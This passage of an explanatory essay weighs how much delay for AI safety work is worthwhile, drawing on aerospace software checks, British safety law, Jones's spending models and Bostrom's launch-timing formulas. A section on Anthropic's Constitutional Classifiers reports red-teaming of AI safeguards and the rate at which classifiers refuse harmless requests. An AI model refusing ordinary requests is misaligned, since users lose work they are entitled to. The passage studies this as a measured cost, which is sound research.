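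The survey records the opinions of people who worked for the industry that pays for the checks, and the checks a company would drop are not always wasteful. NASA's Shuttle managers wanted to end a programme of independent software checks because they thought the reduction in risk did not justify the price. The programme cost $3.2 million a year, about 3 per cent of the cost of the whole process. The National Research Council concluded that the process would be inadequate without those checks, and NASA kept them.

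### When care saves work

Careful planning can also save more time than it takes. Before writing seL4 in C, the standard language for such programs, its developers built a detailed working model of it in another language, Haskell. The model took about two person-years, but the first translation into C then took only three weeks. The total of 2.2 person-years was well below both the four that the formula predicts and the six that Pistachio took. Klein and colleagues conclude that the model saved a lot of time overall, and recommend the method even to teams that don't plan to prove anything. This is one kernel by one skilled team, but other teams would also find a design easier to change before hundreds of other decisions depend on it.

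A study of the Shuttle's records for NASA also found that handling rare conditions better during design and early testing could have prevented more than half of the failures found in late testing, and more than two-thirds of the most severe ones. One of Fishman's sources, a computer scientist at the University of Idaho, says that for other software, 80 per cent of the cost comes after the first version, because the programmers did not get it right.

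A reckless project that spends a year repairing its mistakes may have little advantage over a careful one, which complicates Yudkowsky's comparison. His reckless project can skip the repairs only if the mistakes do not stop it from reaching superintelligence, and some might.

### What AI safeguards have cost

For AI, the clearest published figures are for single safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained smaller models called *classifiers* to read requests and answers and block any that would help somebody make, for example, a chemical weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the main model by 23.7 per cent and made it refuse an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. Attackers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype without finding a method that reliably defeated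 it, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The next design reduced the overhead further. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a light check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier check. The paper reports that the system uses a fortieth of the computing needed to run a heavy check on every exchange, and that it refuses about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

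These are losses of computing power and usefulness. A company can pay a higher computing bill without delaying a release. The 3,000 hours of attacks would take one person about a year and a half, but a hundred people could do them in a week. Any delay would come mainly from repairing and retesting the classifier, because those steps have to be done in sequence.

Classifiers also solve a different problem from the one in Yudkowsky's proposition. They stop users from getting dangerous help, while he is concerned with giving the right goals to a system far more capable than today's. No one has completed a project like that, so there is no way to measure how long it takes.

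### Hard examples, shared work and faster tools

Critics can fairly object that Yudkowsky chose examples where safety is unusually difficult, since rockets, space probes and surgery all leave little room for error. Starting from level D aircraft software would give a figure of 15 per cent, and the staged release that CrowdStrike skipped in 2024 would have added hardly any time. The objection is a good reason not to apply his 50 per cent to an ordinary chatbot, but it matters less for the system he has in mind, which would have to work the first time in conditions that nobody could fully test.

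Even for the Shuttle, some people doubt that so much care was worth it. Cook, a blogger, repeats a rumour that its software cost $1,500 a line, and quotes Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, on whether that was too much: "I think they might be better off with buggy software." Norvig had in mind a former NASA head's argument for flying more missions, more cheaply, and accepting that some would fail. That can work when a failed mission can be flown again, but not when an error is unrecoverable.

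A second objection is that some safety work also improves the product. Customers want an AI that does what they ask, so any competent company would do part of the work anyway, and that part should not count as extra time spent on safety. Hilderman claims that products developed under the aircraft standard have 80 to 90 per cent fewer returns, though this figure again comes from a seller. But customers would not notice many of the precautions on Yudkowsky's list, such as keeping the system off rented computers.

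AI tools may also do much of the safety work. The effect on the delay depends on which work they speed up. Suppose a reckless project takes 12 months and a careful one takes 18. If tools make all the work four times as fast, the projects take 3 and 4.5 months. The careful one still needs 50 per cent more time, but the difference shrinks from six months to six weeks. If the tools speed up everything except the extra safety work, the careful project takes 9 months, three times as long as the reckless one.

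Proofs like seL4's are well suited to automation because a computer can check every step, whether a person or a machine wrote it. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and people still have to get the specification right. In 1992, the crew of the Shuttle *Endeavour* nearly had to abandon a satellite rescue because the software could not calculate the approach. The programmers had followed their specification, which the National Research Council found was wrong.

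## How do regulators and economists decide that more safety costs too much?

A developer who knows how much longer careful work takes still has to decide whether it is worth the time. Regulators of aircraft, factories and power stations have made this kind of decision many times. Some of their rules set a maximum risk that a design must not exceed, whatever the cost. Others require a company to keep reducing a risk until going further would cost far more than it is worth. Economists put a price on risk, and one has applied that price to AI.

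### Fixed limits

Designers of passenger aircraft have to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which means it happens at most about once per billion flight hours. According to Sofema Aviation Services (2024), an aviation training company, the European definition is that nobody expects such a failure during the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. If airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of a type for 3,000 hours each a year over 30 years, or 90 million hours in total, a failure exactly at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of ever happening. But the limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so a design with 100 kinds of failure at the limit would lead to about nine crashes.

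Nobody can test this by flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts. If each of two independent pumps has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in any given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is badly wrong if one leak can disable both pumps.

Developers like fixed limits because they know in advance what they have to achieve. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) makes this point about a British limit on how many people may live near a new reactor. Planners divide the surrounding land into 12 wedges and give more weight to people who live closer to the reactor. A site fails if any wedge exceeds the equivalent of 5,000 people per square kilometre. The firm also says this test is one reason nuclear planning permission is hard to get. A site just over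 the limit fails even if the reactor would have replaced a coal plant, because the test doesn't count what people lose without the reactor.

Under a fixed risk limit, a project therefore takes as long as engineers need to meet the limit, even if that is 20 years. One proposal for AI would cap existential risk at 1 per cent a month, but developers would first need a way to estimate that risk, and AI has no failure records like those for the pumps.

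### Gross disproportion

British law makes more allowance for cost. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable for a mine owner to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk had to be weighed against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could omit a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

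The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, which enforces this duty in most British workplaces, calls it a bias on the side of safety. A company may leave out a precaution only if

C > D × B,

where C is the cost of the precaution, B is the value of the risk it removes (Δp × L in the break-even rule) and D is the *disproportion factor*. Learned Hand's rule for barges amounts to a factor of 1. HSE has no formula for D, but its nuclear inspectors adopted figures that it had submitted to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. They start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

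HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance of exploding in any year. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating this risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, using 2003 prices of about £1.3 million per death and smaller sums for injuries. If that value is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

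A factor of 10 can lengthen a delay by much less than ten times. In the earlier example, where each month of safety work was worth half as much as the month before, the best delay was three months. A factor of 10 would require six months, because the seventh month of work is worth less than a tenth of its cost.

HSE also limits what a company can count as the cost of lost time. An oil company that stops pumping to repair a platform cannot count the value of the oil, because the oil is still in the ground. It can count interest on the late income and any extra running costs. The distinction between delayed and lost income also matters for AI, because a company that releases a model a month late may recover some sales later but loses others for good if the model soon becomes obsolete.

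When Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judges whether a precaution costs too much, it does not consider whether the company can afford it. It also leaves out losses to other people, such as patients who wait longer for a new medical scanner, although they may lose more than its manufacturer does. For an AI that could cure diseases, HSE's method would leave out most of the reason to develop it quickly.

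Companies rarely do this calculation for everyday hazards. If engineers already have an accepted precaution, HSE expects them to use it, and they can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify skipping it. They also can't use one to justify a risk that HSE considers intolerable, so the British system weighs costs only below a fixed limit on risk.

### Complaints from the nuclear industry

Britain built 21 reactors in just under a decade in the 1950s and 1960s, but it has not completed a commercial one since Sizewell B in 1995. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) partly blames regulators and companies for taking the duty to reduce risk too far. It cites a target of limiting public radiation exposure from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. It says repeatedly that "Delay has a cost". But it also blames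 the loss of skilled workers, who retired or changed industry in the 22 years between Sizewell B's completion and the start of work on the next plant, so it does not establish how much of the delay comes from excessive caution.

The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. The taskforce that advised it had asked for a weaker test, under which a precaution need only be proportionate. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) supports the weaker test by citing a 2011 judgment from Britain's highest court, which called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. Nail's law firm had proposed almost the same test to the taskforce. The change would move D closer to 1.

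Reform has been slow. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to rely more on fixed limits. In July 2026, it proposed removing a similar duty, to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", from its rules. It argues that companies could not tell how far below the legal dose limits they had to go, and spent money without a meaningful gain in safety, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the Commission found no scientific support for a safe threshold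 and still assumes that risk rises with dose, even below the limits.

These complaints concern small radiation doses, where another precaution can prevent very little harm. They are a good argument against spending years on a negligible risk, but a much weaker one when a technology might have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

### The price of a small risk

HSE's £1.3 million per death is a value of a statistical life. Economists derive such figures from surveys and from choices people already make, such as taking a more dangerous job for extra pay. US agencies now use about $10 million.

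Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the American figure to AI. Jones is an economist at Stanford University, and he assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over roughly the next decade or two. He calls this a benchmark and notes that in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

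1% × $10 million = $100,000

to each person, which is more than a year's US output per head of about $85,000. People could not pay this from one year's income, but it protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life, and they could spread the payments. Over 10 to 20 years, they would come to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Removing only part of it is worth less, so Jones built a model to calculate how much people should pay.

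### Jones's spending model

In the model, one person stands for everybody and divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of T years, humanity either dies out or survives. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the risk of extinction after spending x, V is the value of life afterwards, and β reduces that value slightly because it lies in the future. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar consumed. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this means

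s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If η is a cautious 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the formula implies that safety should receive 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8 per cent of income.

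The effect of spending changes as people spend more, so Jones also specifies how the risk falls:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

The starting risk is δ₀, and even unlimited spending can remove only a share φ of it. Jones chooses α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) on safety. His baseline has a 1 per cent starting risk, half of it removable, and a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. With ten years until the danger arrives, the best spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

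| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
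| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100 per cent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. When he raised the maximum starting risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent.

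But in a third of the original simulations, the best spending was zero. This happens roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and W is the value of that removable risk in years of output. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best choice would be to spend nothing.

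The average of 8.1 per cent therefore depends heavily on how effective safety spending is. Jones had no measurements of that, so he let effectiveness vary evenly across almost the whole possible range. There may also be too few useful ways to spend the money. Trillions of dollars a year could not quickly produce enough trained safety researchers, and the newcomers Brooks described slowed down the people who had to train them.

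Jones supports his conclusion with a comparison to Covid-19. The pandemic killed about 0.3 per cent of Americans, and the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people limited their economic activity. In an earlier study with two colleagues, which assumed a death rate of 0.44 per cent, Jones estimated that society would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic. He accepts that the emergency was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. People could also see the deaths while deciding what to give up. The comparison is good evidence that a rich country can bear such a loss, but much weaker evidence that people would accept one to avoid a danger many doubt.

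### From income to delay

The same price can be used to judge a delay. Suppose that postponing an AI system by a year costs each American 3 per cent of one year's income of about $86,000, or $2,580. The delay breaks even if it lowers each person's risk of death by

$2,580/$10,000,000 = 0.000258,

or about 0.026 percentage points. If the system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the year's safety work has to remove only about a fortieth of that risk. A month's delay at the same rate would have to remove about 0.002 percentage points. These figures leave out the lives the technology would have saved in the meantime, which could matter far more than the income.

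They also assume that people lose the 3 per cent only once. If AI would raise growth by 3 percentage points every year, a year's delay leaves people about 3 per cent poorer in every later year than they would be without it. Over 40 years, the loss adds up to roughly $103,000 per person at today's income, before discounting. The delay would then have to remove about 1 percentage point of risk to be worthwhile, forty times as much as for a one-time loss. Before using the smaller figure, a policymaker needs to know whether the economy would catch up after the delay.

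### Growth against extinction

Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), starts from the growth that AI could bring and asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to get it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains his simplest version. Society can run an advanced AI for T years and then shut it down. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a hazard rate of extinction δ. Society should keep the AI running until

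u(c)/(u′(c) × c) = g/δ,

where u′(c) is the extra satisfaction from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. If AI adds 10 per cent to consumption each year with a 1 per cent annual risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. With a 2 per cent annual risk, the threshold would be 5, and society should never turn the AI on.

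How soon people reach the threshold depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or 3, extra consumption loses value so fast that satisfaction can never exceed a ceiling. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent annual risk, the rule gives very different answers:

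| γ | Satisfaction from consumption c (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

The difference is even larger if AI could make consumption infinite. With γ at 1, satisfaction would also become infinite, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. With γ at 2, satisfaction could rise only from 6 to 7, which is worth a risk of at most one in seven compared with staying at today's level. There is little evidence about which value of γ would apply, because no society has ever been 55 times as rich per person as the United States is today. The essay adds that the economy would also grow without AI, which further weakens the case for taking the risk.

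The prospect of longer lives raises the acceptable risk because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. A second car adds less than the first, but a healthy year at 90 may be as good as one at 40. Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and discount their own future by 1 per cent a year. Their remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of present satisfaction. If AI halved their death rate, their remaining life would be worth 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. They should accept up to a 25 per cent risk of immediate extinction for that gain, even if AI made nobody richer.

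The forum essay also considers pausing before the AI runs, assuming that running it brings 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent annual risk. A six-month pause that lowers the annual risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent usually does more harm than good, because it delays the growth. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value, so that society runs the AI for a long time and benefits from the lower risk every year. Even then, either the pause has to cut the risk to 0.9 per cent or society has to give more weight to the future. The largest gain is about 3.3 per cent of the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4 per cent. The essay's author warns against taking these figures literally, and later found a coding error in a related calculation of the best length for a pause. With the error corrected, pauses were worthwhile in more cases.

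### When everyone could die at once

The price people put on small risks may not apply to large ones. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death cannot necessarily pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Jones's model partly allows for this, because giving up consumption hurts more as people have less left. It may still be wrong to ask what people would pay to avoid a risk when an AI developer imposes it on them without their choosing it. To accept a 1 per cent chance of being killed, they might demand far more than the $100,000 implied by the same rate.

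The price also assumes that other people survive. A father who buys a safer car expects his children to live on if he dies. HSE argues that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and it allows for this when deciding what is grossly disproportionate. Jones's figures are a reasonable estimate for someone who cares only about himself, because it makes no difference to him whether others die too, but anyone who cares about children, friends or a country should pay more for safety.

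National calculations leave out foreigners, even though extinction would kill them too. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If they alone paid for the year's delay in the example and valued every life on Earth at $10 million, the delay would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.001 percentage points, instead of 0.026. But a delay that kept the technology from everyone would also cost foreigners income, and counting both their lost income and their lives would raise the break-even point again. Leaving out foreigners distorts the result most when one country pays for a precaution that protects the rest.

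Most of these calculations also leave out people not yet born. When Jones adds one future generation, the same size as the present one but with twice as many years left to live per person, the optimal level of spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

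## How long a delay is worthwhile for people now alive, and for future generations?

Adding a single future generation to Jones's model nearly doubled the best level of safety spending. The choice of whom to count can change the best length of a delay even more. Suppose that launching a superintelligence as soon as developers were able to would carry a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. The same formula can then give a best delay of zero or several centuries, depending on whose lives count and how quickly safety work lowers the risk.

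### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, as some writers have, because someone who declines to play is safe, while everyone alive today is going to die anyway unless medicine improves enormously. He prefers to compare it to dangerous surgery that a heart patient needs. In that comparison, the harm of leaving the patient untreated is the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, or about 62 million a year.

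His 2026 paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* view also counts people who may be born later. The paper assumes that a superintelligence working as intended would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving people an average of 1,400 more years of life. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half the world's people are younger than about 30.

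If the only choice is to launch now or never, and launching has a probability x of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. Even a 90 per cent chance of extinction would leave people with an average of 140 years.

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. It falls to 33 per cent, by Bostrom's figures, if superintelligence gives people only 20 extra years. It also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If only one person in ten got it, people would live another 176 years on average after a successful launch and the limit would be 77 per cent, but the other nine would have risked their lives without gaining any extra years.

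An average can also obscure a moral difference. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out that the model then treats a 97 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than a policy certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find that policy monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should like the risk of extinction even less, because the policy would leave about 250 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows when life expectancy rises, and that he had not called such a risk acceptable. He added that killing people on purpose may be worse than allowing a technology to advance, even if the expected deaths are equal.

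### A stopping rule

Developers can also launch later, after more safety work. Suppose the risk at launch starts at p0 and falls at a rate r, so that after T years it is p0e^(−rT). Meanwhile, people die of other causes at a hazard rate h. If life after a successful launch is very long, the years before it matter little, and the best launch date is the one that gives people the greatest chance of surviving both the wait and the launch:

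e^(−hT) × (1 − p0e^(−rT)).

Let p be the risk at a given moment. Waiting another year lowers it by about r × p. The cost of that year is about h × (1 − p), the chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so the best time to launch is when they are equal:

p = h/(h + r).

If the risk is already at or below this level, the best choice is to launch at once. Otherwise the wait is

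T = (1/r) × ln[p0(h + r)/h].

Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live before the launch, but it gives nearly the same dates. He sets h at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, to match the 40 years people have left on average.

Suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent and r is 0.1, meaning that safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk, but the delay does harm equivalent to about 1.25 points. After 9.2 years, the risk is down to 20 per cent. Another year would remove 2 points and do harm equivalent to 2 points, so it is time to launch.

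If r is 2, safety work removes 86 per cent of the remaining risk each year. After 1.9 years the risk is down to 1.2 per cent, and there is little to gain by waiting longer. If r is 0.02, the first year of work removes only 1 point of risk, while the delay does harm equivalent to 1.25 points, so it is better not to wait at all. The worthwhile wait is therefore short when progress is fast, because most of the risk is removed early, and when progress is slow, because the reduction in risk doesn't make up for the years people lose. With these numbers, the longest worthwhile wait is 9.3 years, when the risk falls by about 8 per cent a year.

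Bostrom's results follow the same pattern:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

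Some readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary. The figure matters a great deal if developers must launch now or never, but hardly at all if they can wait. If a successful launch gave people a million years instead, the 9.4-year wait in the table would shrink only to 9.1 years, because people would have more to gain from a launch but also more to lose from a failed one.

The formula treats the rate of safety progress, r, as fixed, but a developer can raise it by hiring more safety researchers or giving them more computing power. Being bad at safety work therefore seems a poor reason to launch sooner. In the example, launching at once gives people a 50 per cent chance of reaching the long life, while raising r from 0.02 to 0.1 and then waiting 9.2 years gives them a 64 per cent chance.

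### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about 5 per cent as much as a year now. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years of present life, and the 40 years are worth about 18. With discounting, success less than doubles the value of a person's life instead of multiplying it by 35, so people should be much less willing to gamble.

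He then supposes that life after the launch would also be twice as good, which makes people more willing to take the risk. Finally, he adds risk aversion. Few people would flip a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, even though they would lose no years on average. Using estimates from studies of health decisions, he assumes that 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, before any discounting.

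The table below applies these changes one after another to a starting risk of 50 per cent. The launch dates are Bostrom's, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Wait if risk falls 1% a year | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
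| 3% discount rate | 44% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People are also risk-averse | 61% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The 97 per cent figure therefore falls by more than half at a discount rate common in economics. The waits change little when safety progress is fast. When it is slow, they range from nothing to 29 years, so people who expect slow progress must decide how much they value the distant future before they can use the model.

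Discounting can also shorten the wait. If life after the launch were enormously better than life now, people would lose more by waiting for it, and a 3 per cent discount rate would work like an extra 3 per cent risk of dying each year. In the example where r is 0.1, the wait would fall from 9.2 years to 3.4.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and r at 0.1, a patient with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should want to launch at once, while someone with a 1 per cent chance should want to wait 17 years.

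Many policymakers give extra weight to people who are worse off, which philosophers call *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait for better odds. He adds that people in poor countries don't have more time to wait, even though they are younger on average, because people in rich countries live so much longer that they still have more years left.

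The argument depends on who counts as worse off. On one view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. Young people would then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could take away decades that old people have already had. The best delay would therefore be much longer. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

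The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it also weakens Bostrom's argument that the sick should accept more risk. A patient who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health thinks it would make life at most 9 per cent better. Bostrom's calculation assumes that life would become twice as good, although he also has in mind wealth and other improvements that the patients were not asked about.

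Old people also care about their grandchildren, who could wait longer, while young people care about their parents and grandparents. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

### A more realistic death rate

The hazard rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average lifespan but overstates the number of deaths. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, it implies 205 million deaths a year, whereas the actual figure is 62 million, or about 0.76 per cent of the population. A constant hazard exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay because it spreads the risk of dying evenly over their lives, while most people have a low risk for decades and a high risk at the end.

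With h at 0.76 per cent, the wait in the middle example (r = 0.1) rises from 9.2 years to about 20. The developer would launch when the risk had fallen to 7 per cent rather than 20 per cent. More than a billion people would die of other causes during those 20 years, but the chance that the launch would kill everyone would be 43 percentage points lower than at the start.

Twenty years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If it reaches 1 per cent a year by the time of the launch, the rule gives a wait of 17 years, still nearly twice as long as with Bostrom's rate. The death rate makes an even bigger difference when safety progress is slow. With r at 0.02, the rule gives no wait at a death rate of 2.5 per cent, and a wait of about 20 years at 1 per cent.

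Bostrom's appendices don't correct for this. They keep the annual death rate constant at 1/40, except in one variation where it jumps or drops once, when the AI becomes ready to launch. He discusses how the best date differs between old and young people, but the formulas give everyone the same chance of dying each year.

The single drop in the death rate represents a medical breakthrough that does not need superintelligence. If the rate fell to 1/1,400, the simple rule would give a wait of about 43 years. Bostrom finds smaller changes, partly because he assumes that safety work slows down after an early burst and discounts the future. But in one of his examples, treatments are about to reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent, and waiting 50 years becomes reasonable.

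Several readers objected that he never estimates how likely such treatments are. The criticism is fair because the harm of waiting depends on how many people will die in the meantime. Someone who expects ordinary medicine to defeat ageing within 30 years has little reason to accept a large risk to get the same result sooner.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

The best length of delay changes again if we count future people. In 2003, Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity might lose by being slow to develop technology. The cluster of galaxies that includes our own has perhaps 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could eventually live around each one, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

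This looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose humanity could flourish for N years after it develops the technology. A delay of D years loses at most D of them. Lowering the risk of extinction by Δp saves Δp × N years in expectation, so the delay is worthwhile if

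D < Δp × N.

With a future of a billion years, one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years, or 10 million years.

The delay worth accepting is proportional to how long humanity would otherwise last. If that is another million years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10,000 years; if it is another thousand, ten years. If future years are discounted at 1 per cent a year, the entire future is worth only 100 present years, and the same reduction is worth a delay of about one year. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on valuing a life equally whenever it is lived, and on counting the creation of additional happy lives as a benefit.

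Ten million years is also only the break-even delay, not the best one. Most of the useful safety work would take less time, and humanity might not survive that long.

### Extinction risk during the wait

Nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers could end humanity while developers are making AI safer. In Binder's model, these dangers limit how long a delay is worthwhile. He assumes that a launch either makes humanity permanently safe or kills everyone, and he looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of reaching safety.

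This leads to the same stopping rule, except that h is now the yearly risk of human extinction from other causes. Individual deaths no longer count against waiting, because new people replace those who die. If h is 0.1 per cent a year, the developer in the middle example should wait about 39 years, until the risk from launching falls to 1 per cent.

Nobody knows the true extinction risk. Natural dangers such as asteroids account for very little of it. One estimate, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite in *Existential Risk and Growth*, puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. The table shows how much the yearly risk of waiting matters when the launch starts with a 50 per cent risk:

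| What people risk by waiting | Yearly rate h | Wait if r = 2 | Wait if r = 0.1 | Wait if r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own death, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 1.9 years | 9.2 years | none |
| Their own death, at today's world rate | 0.76% | 2.4 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| Human extinction, at an assumed rate | 0.1% | 3.5 years | 39 years | 118 years |
| Human extinction from natural causes only | 1 in 870,000 | 6.8 years | 107 years | 454 years |

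Even in the last row, the waits are far shorter than ten million years. After 107 years of steady progress, the risk of launching is down to about 1 in 87,000, and even a tiny background risk makes further waiting a bad idea.

People who disagree about future generations can still agree on a delay of a few years if safety work is fast. They disagree most when safety work is slow. If it is slow (r = 0.02), someone who accepts Bostrom's death rate and counts only living people would launch immediately, while someone who wants humanity to survive would wait more than a century.

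All of these figures are based on the assumption that the risk keeps falling at the same rate. If researchers run out of useful ideas after ten years, the later decades of waiting add danger without making the launch any safer.

### Can faster progress make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who want humanity to survive should usually want technology to develop faster. In their simplest model, the risk of extinction in any given year depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk then depends on how long humanity spends at each level of technology, so moving through a risky level faster lowers the total.

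Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous period with a hazard of 1 per cent a year before it becomes safe. If the period lasts 50 years, humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving it. If all technology develops twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78 per cent. Permanently stopping progress partway through would be fatal, because even a small hazard eventually leads to disaster if it lasts forever.

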